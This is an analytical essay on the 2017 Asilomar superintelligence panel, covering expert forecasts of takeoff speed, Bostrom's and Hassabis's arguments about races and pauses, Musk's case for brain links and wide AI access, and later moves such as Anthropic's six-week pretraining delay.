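Grace and colleagues asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or around 2061. Researchers with first degrees from Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, and those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away. Walsh surveyed AI and robotics experts and got similar medians, 2061 for the AI experts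 and 2065 for the roboticists.

The wording of the question greatly affected the answers. The researchers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation instead of every task. The two questions are logically very close, but the even-odds date moved from 45 years away to 122. If trained researchers answering alone and in writing can differ by 77 years over nearly the same question, a one-word answer given on stage deserves little weight.

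The respondents also gave a median probability of 10% that machines would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence, with the middle half of the answers between 1% and 25%. Most researchers thought even a two-year takeoff unlikely, while some of the panellists expected the step to take only days. For the long-run effect on humanity, the respondents gave median probabilities of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction, 10% to a bad one, 25% to a good one and 20% to an extremely good one. Even so, 48% wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority than it had, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

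These findings are consistent with the panel's answers. A researcher who gave even odds by 2061 could also have answered "yes" or "probably" to Tegmark's second question. The survey adds dates and doubts that the format of the round did not allow for.

In the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2,778 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, earlier than previously forecast. Their median probability that vastly better machines would follow within two years of its arrival was still 10%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened at all, the median expert expected it in 2050.

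## The superintelligence panel on how fast it will come and whether it can be slowed

The nine panellists agreed that superintelligence would come, but not on how long takeoff would last. Tegmark polled them on this and said the timescale makes a huge difference. *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence*, published by 33rd Square the following month, reports that the consensus was years, apart from Musk, whom it describes as playing to the crowd. But Marketing AI Institute reports that several panellists said years and others said days. Neither account quotes anyone but Musk as saying days, so he may well have been the only one.

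Musk hedged his answer, saying that if an AI became as smart as the smartest and most inventive human, "it could be only a matter of days" before it was smarter than all of humanity put together. Those days would start only once somebody had built human-level AI, but the coverage in Big Think makes it sound as though somebody expected superintelligence within the week. Big Think wrote that the predictions "ranged from days to years" just after calling the arrival of such an AI a matter of when.

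### Days or years

The usual argument for a fast takeoff is the intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one more quickly than the last. If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will take less than two years in total. But if improvements become harder to find as quickly as the machine gets better at finding them, each round takes as long as the last, and ten rounds take ten years. Acceleration alone would not be enough for Musk's estimate of "days", because even the first round would have to finish within a few days. The accounts don't record why the other panellists said years. One possible reason is that each new design could need weeks of training or new chips.

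Selman expected "an uneven process", with machines passing people in some areas before others, and this complicates both answers. Suppose a program surpasses every mathematician fifteen years before it acquires ordinary common sense. Takeoff would last at least fifteen years if measured from the first date, but it might be almost immediate if measured from the second, because by then the machine would be far ahead in nearly everything else.

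Kurzweil predicted that people would recognise human-level AI only after a few years of controversy, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's timescale of days. Nobody would still be arguing about whether a machine had reached human level if it were already smarter than humanity. Kurzweil thought a slow takeoff might be better, according to 33rd Square. But if he was right that people will recognise human-level AI only in hindsight, developers who plan to be careful during the transition may not notice that it has started.

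In May 2026 Hassabis spoke of "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) added that AI systems were not yet getting better on their own. This fits Selman's picture fairly well, since machines took over part of AI research before they could do all of it, but it doesn't refute Musk, whose threshold was a machine equal to the most inventive human.

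### Harris on distant dates

Harris said that people who think superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away find that "totally consoling", but that they are wrongly comforted because they are assuming they know how long it will take to build it safely, and that this is enough time.

He was right that the arrival date alone doesn't determine whether the safety work will be done in time. If the work takes 60 years, a century is enough if people start now, but not if they wait 50 years. But he went too far in calling it an "illusion that the time horizon matters", because however long the work takes, 100 years is more likely to be enough than 10. His argument is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't support the idea that an early arrival would be as safe as a late one.

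### Bostrom's lead

Bostrom was more concerned with the last few months before superintelligence. He had given his talk on control and governance earlier that afternoon. His slides begin with the session's question, what the likely outcomes are if somebody develops human-level AI. They then show a series of remarks by Lee Sedol, the Go champion, before giving the one-word answer "Superintelligence". In October 2015, having seen an earlier match, Lee expected to beat AlphaGo "by a near landslide". By 12 March 2016, he "kind of felt powerless". The example shows how badly an expert can misjudge a machine from its past performance, though a single game is a poor model of intelligence in general.

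In his slides, Bostrom then listed three tasks people can work on now to make a good outcome likely: solve intelligence, "scalable control" (control methods that keep working as the AI becomes more capable) and the governance problem. For governance, he wanted leading groups to trust one another, to coordinate their research later on or ideally pool it, and to commit credibly to sharing the benefits and the influence.

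On the panel, he began with how difficult it would be to slow everybody down. In the partial transcript by the Trustless Computing Association, he calls the speed of AI progress "a fairly hard variable to change very much", because big forces are pushing on it. So he looked for "the highest elasticity option", an economics term for the option that would change most for a given effort. He suggested that "perhaps" this was to make sure that whoever gets there first has enough of a lead to slow down for a few months during the transition.

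A calculation shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose the final safety work takes three months, nobody can do it until the AI is nearly finished, and the rival doesn't slow down or stop for its own safety work. The leader can either halt for the three months or continue at half speed while it does the work. At half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month. The figures are illustrative and not Bostrom's, although the leads roughly cover the range on his slides.

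| Lead at the start | Position after a three-month halt | Time at half speed before the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 21 months ahead | 48 months |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | 12 months |
| 1 month | 2 months behind | 2 months |
| None | 3 months behind | None |

A developer with a six-month lead can do all the safety work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead has to choose between the two. Bostrom guesses that the lead would be "a few months" in a world where developers share a great deal, which is roughly enough to do both. This explains why he advises "openness" only "for now", since developers who kept sharing everything until the end would have no time to spare for safety work.

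The calculation assumes that the leader knows how big its lead is. If it thinks its lead is equally likely to be six months or one month, a three-month halt gives it an even chance of losing first place. A rival that steals the nearly finished model eliminates the lead at once, so a developer that wants time for safety work also needs good security.

The value of a lead also depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts five days, a developer one month ahead can reach superintelligence before its rival reaches human level, without having done any of the three months of safety work. If takeoff lasts two years, a developer six months ahead is only a quarter of the way through when its rival begins, and the world has to deal with several very capable systems at once. A short lead can therefore be long enough to win but far too short for the safety work, especially if Musk was right that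 takeoff would take days.

### The case against a dominant leader

One objection to Bostrom's plan is that it favours a single dominant developer. A longer lead leaves others less able to check the leader, and Bostrom acknowledges this danger in his slides.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, later made the case for accepting that danger. They argue that developers in a race invest less in safety research, are less willing to delay while they install and test control methods, and are less able to use methods that make the AI perform worse. If the resulting risk is great enough, it could make sense to prefer a path that gives one actor a "decisive strategic advantage". That actor could then, if necessary, stabilise the world by taking central control of the dangerous technology or by monitoring everyone closely enough to stop its destructive use in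 time.

Their argument works only if trusting the dominant actor is less dangerous than the race. Bostrom's proposal to pool research among several groups would help, because each could watch the others. The promise to share benefits and influence is a weaker safeguard, because the developer may become powerful enough to break it. A lead also gives a company time to be careful, but the company could just as well use its six months to sell the product or get further ahead.

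There is also a case for hurrying. Bostrom and colleagues point out that superintelligence might free people from ageing, so people who would have benefited could die during a delay. Someone who cares a lot about people alive today may therefore accept more risk to get superintelligence sooner.

Bostrom said it would be great if the transition went slowly, but that this was "very hard to see" given the huge advantages of getting to superintelligence first. He thought it might go slowly only if a single developer could "stop and think", and added that this was "maybe" an argument for a society in which AI was restricted and unified. This is a stronger condition than the six-month lead in his other remark, because a developer with that lead still has rivals.

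### Hassabis and the race

Hassabis said that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols or procedures, or perhaps agree to verify their systems even if "it's going to take 3 years". He thought "that would be a good thing". These quotations come from the same transcript, whose wording differs in places from other versions.

Three years is longer than any lead in Bostrom's slides, so a developer that stopped that long to verify its system would lose even a two-year lead and finish a year behind. One careful leader may be enough if safety work takes a few months, but if it takes years, the main competitors have to wait together. Bostrom and Hassabis may have differed less about strategy than about how long safety work would take, although Hassabis probably meant his figure as an example, not an estimate.

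When asked which core challenge people should tackle immediately, Hassabis chose the coordination problem. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety because safety adds nothing to the AI's capability and may even reduce it slightly. He expected this to be a big issue globally, and a hard one once national governments were involved. The fifth Asilomar principle, on race avoidance, also addresses corner-cutting on safety.

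Hassabis ran DeepMind, one of the laboratories that would have had to wait, but he did not promise that it ever would. No account of the panel reports that he or anyone else named a capability at which development should stop, agreed to let outsiders decide, or offered to slow down if a rival did the same. The panelists spoke about what developers in general should or might do.

### Hassabis on pauses after 2017

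Hassabis refused to sign FLI's 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for six months. Sebastian Mallaby's recent book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, gives his explanation. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," he told Mallaby. He argued that only the people who signed would have stopped, that nobody would have monitored them, and that a pause would need the whole world, including China. Mallaby himself has called for urgent regulation in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026).

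He then argued that a long pause could make matters worse. If AI research stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, a lone programmer might end up with a home computer as powerful as a data centre. He thought there was "maybe" some hope at present because only a few developers led the field and they all knew each other, but that after a moratorium everyone would be at the mercy of random newcomers.

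The argument about chips is good against a ten-year halt that covers only AI research. It is much weaker against a six-month halt, because chips improve only a little in that time, and it doesn't apply to an agreement that also restricts chips. His objection that only the signatories would stop is stronger, and it is consistent with what he said at Asilomar, where he wanted the most capable developers to act together. But it also means his support for slowing down has always depended on other people agreeing.

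By February 2025, countries seemed no closer to agreement. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Hassabis told Axios that the more AI became a race, the harder it would be to keep safe, and that rules had "to be international". According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he had no specific plan for achieving this. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's communiqué on AI safety.

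By July 2026, Hassabis had proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be along the lines of FINRA, the industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under government oversight. The body would test the most capable models before release, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. Laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months and believed the other main laboratory leaders agreed "at a high level", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

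This is much more concrete than anything he said in 2017, and other developers did move towards his position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. But 30 days is much shorter than three years. A month may be enough to test whether a model can help somebody build a weapon, though it is unlikely to be enough to verify a superintelligence, the kind of system the Asilomar panel was discussing.

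### Anthropic's six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Bostrom had given the panel much the same reason for doubting that anyone would slow down.

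In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He also described the harm of going too slowly, recalling that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Musk and Altman quickly agreed, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Musk and Hassabis, two of the nine Asilomar panellists, thus backed Amodei's call, at least in principle.

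Whether one company should pause alone was more controversial. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports secondhand Anthropic's earlier position that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. The bottom half of the table above shows this case, in which a leader that halts for longer than its lead becomes a follower.

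*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a more limited version, in which a company would stop work on new capabilities, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause did not lead others to pause. This limits the company's loss of position and gives rivals a reason to join in. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

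On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main paragraph of the announcement. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

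Along with the delay, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing the frontier to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks of complete inactivity would cut its lead by about half. But it stopped only the pretraining run and continued other research. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that models the course of AI development, has a median estimate that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about one-twentieth of the six weeks, although it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's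 "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Anthropic's stated aim for the delay was to be better prepared before training one particular model, and its staff gained the full six weeks for this. The small figure measures when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it doesn't make the delay pointless. Still, the delay fell well short of Bostrom's description of a leader slowing down for some months in the middle of the transition.

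Anthropic's other experiment is to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This is closer to Bostrom's idea because it could slow the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff. Lifland estimates that, if the wait stayed in force throughout takeoff, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland notes that these estimates are highly uncertain.

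Lifland supports the waiting periods but thinks they are much too short. The project thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Axios' *First look* (2026) described its July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international deal. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first and believes AI can be built safely.

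## The superintelligence panel on power, regulation and a good outcome

Musk wanted the panel to decide what future to aim for. He had said that the world was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, so for him the remaining question was "what is a world that we would like to be in" once superintelligence exists. He left out a third possibility, that people choose not to build it and civilisation continues. He may have dismissed this for the reason Bostrom gave, that the pressure to build it first is too strong, but in the published extracts neither man gave an argument that rules it out.

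### A faster link to the machine

Musk began by saying that people are already cyborgs, and that anyone with an internet connection has more power than the President of the United States had 30 years earlier. He said people are limited by bandwidth, the amount of information a connection can carry each second. Output is especially slow because people type with their fingers, which he called "meat sticks".

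He described the brain as having two layers: the limbic system, which is involved in emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does the reasoning. He said phones and computers form a third, "digital tertiary layer". The first two communicate well, but their link to the third is weak. Big Think quotes him as wanting "a high bandwidth interface to the cortex", so that AI would be tied to people's consciousness and will.

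Musk explained more fully why he thought a faster connection would make AI safer when he spoke a few months later to the writer Tim Urban for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. In his view, if people are too slow to talk to, the AI will act independently of them, and the more separate it is from them, the more likely it is to turn on them. An AI with a fast enough link would instead relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system.

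The comparison is less comforting than Musk intended, because the cortex doesn't reliably serve the older drives. People diet and use contraception. A faster link also wouldn't make people think faster. Urban's article includes figures from the neuroscientist Moran Cerf that put human thought at about 30 bits per second. At that rate, a day's thinking comes to about 324 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. A superintelligence would have to wait for its human partner or make most of the decisions itself. When Urban raised the gap in speed, Musk admitted that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but he called it "directionally correct".

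### Neuralink before its announcement

Musk unveiled Neuralink, a company that aims to connect brains to computers, in March 2017. Metz puts its backing at $100 million. The company had already started when Musk spoke at Asilomar. According to Reuters' *Neuralink co-founder departs Musk-backed startup* (2022), Paul Merolla helped launch it in 2016 and worked on its chip design.

Conn's caption to the conference group photo lists Merolla next to Philip Sabes, a neuroscientist who was also on Neuralink's founding team. It also lists Shivon Zilis, who later became the company's director of operations and special projects, according to Fortune (2023). At least two founders of Musk's unannounced brain-link company were therefore among the guests when he told the audience that a good future needed a direct link to the brain. No report of the panel mentions him disclosing this.

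He may well have started the company because he believed the argument, so founding it doesn't make his answer a sales pitch. He was also already funding work on wide access to AI, his other condition for a good future. At the 2016 Code Conference, he warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few and pointed to OpenAI as a way of spreading it, according to Fox Business' *Musk Issues Warning About 'Super AI'*. Viewers in January 2017 could have known about his stake in OpenAI, but most could not have known about Neuralink.

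### Chalmers on a world without consciousness

Before Musk set out his plan, Chalmers warned that people might fill the world with superhuman machines, "none of whom is conscious". Consciousness here means subjective experience, or what it feels like to be someone. Chalmers said that many people, with a wide variety of views, think a life needs consciousness to have any meaning or value. On that view, a world without it could not be a good outcome, however intelligent its inhabitants were. Big Think's *Automation Nightmare* quotes him as calling such a world "a 0 outcome, and among the worst possible outcomes".

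Those two descriptions aren't quite consistent, because a world full of suffering would be worse than zero. He probably meant that it would waste all the value the future could have had. The argument also holds only if the machines replace people. If humans live alongside unconscious machines, human experiences still count, and the machines' lack of consciousness does no harm in itself.

As a remedy, Chalmers suggested that "maybe" there is an imperative to build human-like AGI, because nobody has a complete theory of consciousness and people can be most confident about it in cases that resemble their own. But he did not specify in the quoted remarks whether a machine should resemble people in its behaviour or in how it works inside, and a machine could behave like a person without working like one.

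A conscious machine might also suffer. As an invented example, if human-like machines have a 90% chance of being conscious, and conscious machines' lives are equally likely to be worth +1 or −2, the expected value is −0.45 per machine. That is worse than the zero Chalmers wanted to avoid, so his remedy also needs some assurance that the machines' lives would be good.

Musk's merger of people and machines would address part of this worry, because conscious people would still exist. Neither man makes this connection in the published extracts.

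### Who holds the power

Musk's second condition was that anyone who wanted AI could have it. He said that if only a small group had it, its members could become "dictators", while wide access would make society "more egalitarian than today". Near the end of the discussion, he quoted a line he attributed to Lord Acton, the Victorian historian, that "freedom consists of the distribution of power and despotism in its concentration". Big Think quotes him as concluding that as long as anyone could get AI and people had a faster way to communicate with it, "I think the future will be good". About 16 minutes earlier, he had said the same two conditions would make a good future "most likely".

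Kurzweil doubted that technology alone could bring this about. In the Trustless Computing Association's partial transcript, he asked the audience to imagine that researchers had built the safest AI possible but had let the political system become "totalitarian and evil", either in one part of the world or under a world government. The philosopher Patrick Lin recalled the same point in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He also recalled Harris saying that people could still misuse a perfect AI even if God dropped it down to them that day. Lin was speaking from memory, so his wording is less reliable than his account of the general idea.

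Kurzweil's point is a serious problem for Musk's plan. A government that controls who gets AI can take it away from its opponents, so wide access depends on the politics it is supposed to protect. Brain implants could make this worse, since a totalitarian state would gain a great deal from reading or influencing its citizens' thoughts.

Kurzweil was less convincing when he argued that "Human AI is by definition at human levels, therefore is human". According to 33rd Square, he concluded that making AI ethical is the same problem as making people ethical. But a machine could match every human ability without having human motives, so the methods that help make people ethical might not work on it.

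Hassabis thought people hadn't paid enough attention to how many AIs there should be in the world or who would set their goals. He didn't propose an answer to either question.

Erik Brynjolfsson, an MIT economist in the audience, picked up on what Musk had said "at the end" about democratising AI, so he probably spoke after the Acton quotation. He asked whether AI tended towards winner-take-all effects, because whoever is ahead can pull further ahead, or whether wider access was possible. He also asked what mechanisms could produce the widely shared prosperity that Musk had suggested.

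Suppose the better of two AI systems wins 60% of the customers, and each company spends its income on building the next version. The leader then has one and a half times as much to spend as its rival, so its next system will probably be further ahead. Everyone can still buy access to both. So Musk's condition that anyone can get AI could be met even if most of the profit, and control over what the systems do, went to one company. In the partial transcript, no one clearly answers Brynjolfsson.

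Nobody who wrote about the panel seems to have quoted Russell or Tallinn on any of these questions. Their prepared talks at the conference can't show how either of them replied to Musk.

### Whether wide access is safe

An obvious objection to giving everyone powerful AI is that some people would use it to do terrible harm. Musk's best answer, given in Urban's article, is an analogy with Superman. If everyone came from Superman's home planet, no single Superman could rule the rest, but a lone Superman with Hitler's personality would put everyone in trouble. OpenAI was meant to publish its discoveries so that many developers would be close behind whoever built powerful AI first. Urban acknowledged that publishing would also help malicious developers and called this "a serious concern".

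The Superman argument works fairly well against a would-be dictator, who has to defeat everybody else and keep them defeated, but badly against someone who only wants to destroy, because that person may need to succeed just once. Suppose five billion people have superintelligent AI and one in a million of them tries to cause a global catastrophe, making 5,000 attempts. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that they stop all of them is only about 0.7%. To have an even chance of stopping them all, defenders would need to limit each attempt's chance of success to about 1 in 7,200.

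These figures depend on the assumptions that the attempts are independent, that defenders don't learn from the early ones, and that a single person with AI could cause a global catastrophe. Wide access may be safe if AI helps defenders much more than attackers, but Musk gave no reason in his quoted remarks to expect that it will.

Wide access would also remove the lead that Bostrom wanted the top developer to have, along with the time for safety work that the lead would provide. Musk's plan would reduce the danger from one powerful developer but increase the danger from haste and malicious users.

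The published extracts and recollections don't show anyone on stage making this objection to Musk. Kurzweil and Harris both talked about misuse, but Kurzweil's example was a government, and Lin doesn't recall Harris saying who would do it. Bostrom came closest in his talk earlier that afternoon, when he warned in his slides of technology that would let a small group destroy the world. Much of the audience had therefore probably just heard the objection when Musk argued for wide access.

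### The reluctant case for a regulator

The Trustless Computing Association's transcript ends with an unattributed remark in favour of regulation. The speaker is not the biggest fan of regulators, because they are "a bit of a buzz kill", but thinks a danger to the public needs a government agency. Aircraft, cars, drugs and food all have regulators, and the speaker says AI "has to fall in the category of a public risk" and expects it to be regulated.

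The speaker was almost certainly Musk. Big Think attributes the "buzzkill" phrase to him, and the speaker mentions dealing with car regulators all the time, which fits the head of Tesla much better than anyone else on the panel. Musk also used the same four examples when he spoke to US governors that July.

A regulator could restore some of the time for safety work that wide access takes away by making all the developers stop at the same time, but only within one country. Slate Star Codex's notes on the conference suggest regulation for an AI race within a country and cooperation for one between countries.

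Musk's examples also don't fit easily with AI that anyone can have. Almost anyone can buy a plane ticket, but only a few companies can build an airliner, and regulators have to approve the design before it carries passengers. Aviation is therefore a good model for letting everyone use AI systems that a few approved developers make, but a poor one for letting everyone have the technology itself, as OpenAI's policy of publishing its discoveries was meant to do. Musk may have meant only the use of approved systems, but his quoted remarks don't make this clear.

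### Musk's position after 2017

Musk was much less reluctant by July 2017, when he spoke to the governors. According to e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he now contrasted AI with cars, aircraft, drugs and food, arguing that failures in those industries had harmed some people, whereas AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Regulation usually comes years after a series of disasters, which he thought would be too late for AI.

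He wanted regulators to tell every team to "just pause and make sure this is safe", as Fortune (2017) quotes him. Otherwise, shareholders would ask why their company wasn't developing AI faster when its competitor was. The Nevada Independent reports that he expected companies to "squawk" and threaten to leave the country, but doubted they would go, pointing out that Boeing had stayed in the United States.

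Musk continued to support a regulator in later years. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Elon Musk*, he called for a government agency to oversee anything related to AI, comparing it to the authorities for drugs and aircraft. In April 2023, he said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to press for AI regulation, according to Fortune (2023). In August 2024, he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it.

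In March 2023, Musk signed FLI's letter calling for a six-month pause, but in the same month he set up xAI to build large AI models. A new competitor spreads power among more developers, which is consistent with the Acton quotation. But it also adds another team to the race, and xAI put Musk under the competitive pressure he had described to the governors.

At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model in July 2025, he said that AI would probably be good for humanity and that, even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. He no longer made his hopes depend on either of the two conditions he had set in 2017. But in September 2026, he agreed with Amodei's call for developers to slow down.

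xAI has given the public wide access to only some of its models. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when Grok 4 was already on sale. Publishing an older model lets outsiders study and adapt it while the company keeps its lead, so it doesn't give everyone the equal power that Musk described at Asilomar.

The brain link has fallen much further behind. Musk told Urban in 2017 that people should not develop superintelligence "too far" before they could merge with it. Neuralink's first human patient, a paralysed man, received his implant in January 2024 and could then move a computer cursor by thinking.

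## The other panels, on human-level AI, safety research, economics and law

A few hours before the superintelligence panel, eight people discussed whether anyone would build human-level AI and what was still in the way. They were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, LeCun, Etzioni, Hassabis, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Tom Gruber of Apple and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab. All eight worked on AI for a living, compared with four of the nine on the superintelligence panel. Hassabis, Kurzweil and LeCun gave talks before the discussion, and Bengio had spoken on the same subject the previous day.

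Nobody seems to have published a transcript of this panel, but Bengio and LeCun let FLI post their slides, which are detailed enough to show what each thought was missing.

### Bengio's missing pieces

In *Creating Human-Level AI*, Bengio (2017) titled his slide on the state of the field "Still Far Away". He wrote that every industrial success so far relied on supervised learning, in which a network learns to label data from many examples labelled by people. Such networks, he wrote, "cheat by picking on surface regularities". His example was a network that treats greenery in the background as a sign that an animal is present. Such a network might do well on wildlife photographs but miss a cow in a car park.

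He listed seven things that were missing, six of them research problems. He wanted machines to learn more on their own, to discover the causes behind what they observe, and to imagine completely new situations, including "rarely observed dangerous states". The third ability matters for safety because a self-driving car can't safely learn about cliffs by trial and error. He also wanted machines to learn a new idea from one example, to work over several time scales at once, and to really understand language, which he thought would take a lot of common sense. The seventh was enough computing power for a model big enough to hold what a person knows, which money could buy.

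Bengio noted that two-year-olds already know intuitive physics. His slides used children as a measure of what machines could not yet do. They listed what a learner has to be able to do, and left open whether a machine would do it the way a brain does. Kurzweil relied much more on the brain. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, he had argued that the neocortex repeats one basic pattern recogniser millions of times, and that engineers could build a mind on the same plan. If he was right, brain science would supply much of what machines still lacked.

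### LeCun's missing link

LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, said the biggest obstacle was that machines lack common sense, which he described as the ability "to fill in the blanks". One of his examples was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". A reader knows that "it" means the trophy, and that if the last word were "small", "it" would mean the suitcase. Such puzzles are called Winograd schemas, and Selman's question about the Styrofoam ball is another.

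LeCun thought machines would acquire common sense by watching the world, predicting what comes next or what they cannot see, and correcting themselves. He called this kind of learning "the missing link", and he supported the claim with a calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds. To set every connection from experience, a person would need about 100,000 pieces of information per second, a rate that only the senses can supply. A parent who named one object every second for a whole lifetime, at ten bits per name, would provide 10¹⁰ bits, or one ten-thousandth of what the brain needs.

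The calculation assumes that experience has to set each connection separately. Genes may set some of them, and a brain could probably work with many of them set only roughly. But the gap is so large that the conclusion holds even if both are true to a fair extent.

LeCun also compared learning to a cake. Reinforcement learning, in which a machine gets an occasional reward, was the cherry, because each reward carries only a few bits. Supervised learning was the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Predictive learning was the sponge, with millions, though he added that "these are unreliable bits!" Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was best known for reinforcement learning, was on the same programme. LeCun headed a later slide "Not a jab at RL" and wrote on it that reinforcement learning without a model of the world works in games but "doesn't really work in the real world".

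The hard part was that the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or one metre to the right, and a machine is trained to minimise the squared error of its predictions. If it always predicts the right, its squared error is zero half the time and four the other half, an average of two. If it predicts the middle, its squared error is always one. So it learns to predict the middle, where the ball never ends up. A machine trained this way to predict video averages the possible futures and produces a blur.

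LeCun's best hope for avoiding the blur was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates pictures and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The first improves by producing pictures that the second classifies as real, which a blurry average would not achieve. LeCun called GANs "extremely promising", although he admitted when showing his own video predictions that he was far from a complete solution. Bengio agreed closely with him on the problem but was less enthusiastic about GANs. He considered them part of the current frontier but found them hard to train and still unsatisfactory at extracting abstract ideas.

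### The doubters in the morning

At least three of the morning's eight panellists, LeCun, Etzioni and Bengio, publicly doubted that superintelligence was an urgent danger. *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, January 2016) counted Bengio among the public sceptics. Bengio had said that in the foreseeable future he was worried about job losses and misuse, such as bad military uses and manipulative advertising, and "not computers taking over the world". FLI put none of the three on the panel about what superintelligence would bring.

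Their doubts differed, as a user called Vika, probably Krakovna, pointed out in a comment on V_V's post. According to the comment, Andrew Ng thought human-level AI "ridiculously far away" and saw no use in predicting more than five years ahead, whereas LeCun and Bengio thought it far from imminent but approved of people working on the long term. Etzioni told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 to 100 years. According to the same article, programs routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 Aristo, a program from Etzioni's institute, correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on such a test.

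Other panel members were more hopeful. At a New York symposium a year earlier, Hassabis had hoped for major progress within decades, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2016), while Horvitz had warned that human-level AI might be quite far off. Banavar described intelligence as the ability to take in information from every source and use it to predict and adapt, and said it was "entirely in the realm of possibility" for machines to do that (Conn, *How Smart Can AI Get?*, 2017).

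Having LeCun and Etzioni on stage probably wouldn't have changed the afternoon's answers on whether superintelligence is possible. LeCun was describing a path to AI, and Etzioni was willing to discuss dangerous AI if people gave it a long enough time frame. They would have made more difference once the panel moved on to takeoff and danger, where somebody needed to ask how a machine without common sense would get to the point where Musk's "matter of days" would begin.

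### What became of the obstacles

Machines got much of their common sense from text, through large language models that learn by predicting words. LeCun's 2017 list of ways to fill in blanks already included filling in missing words, but the predictive systems he showed worked on pictures and video. The transformer design behind large language models relies on attention, a method by which a network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. Bengio had a slide on attention at Asilomar and listed it under recent progress, since he and two colleagues had already used it for machine translation.

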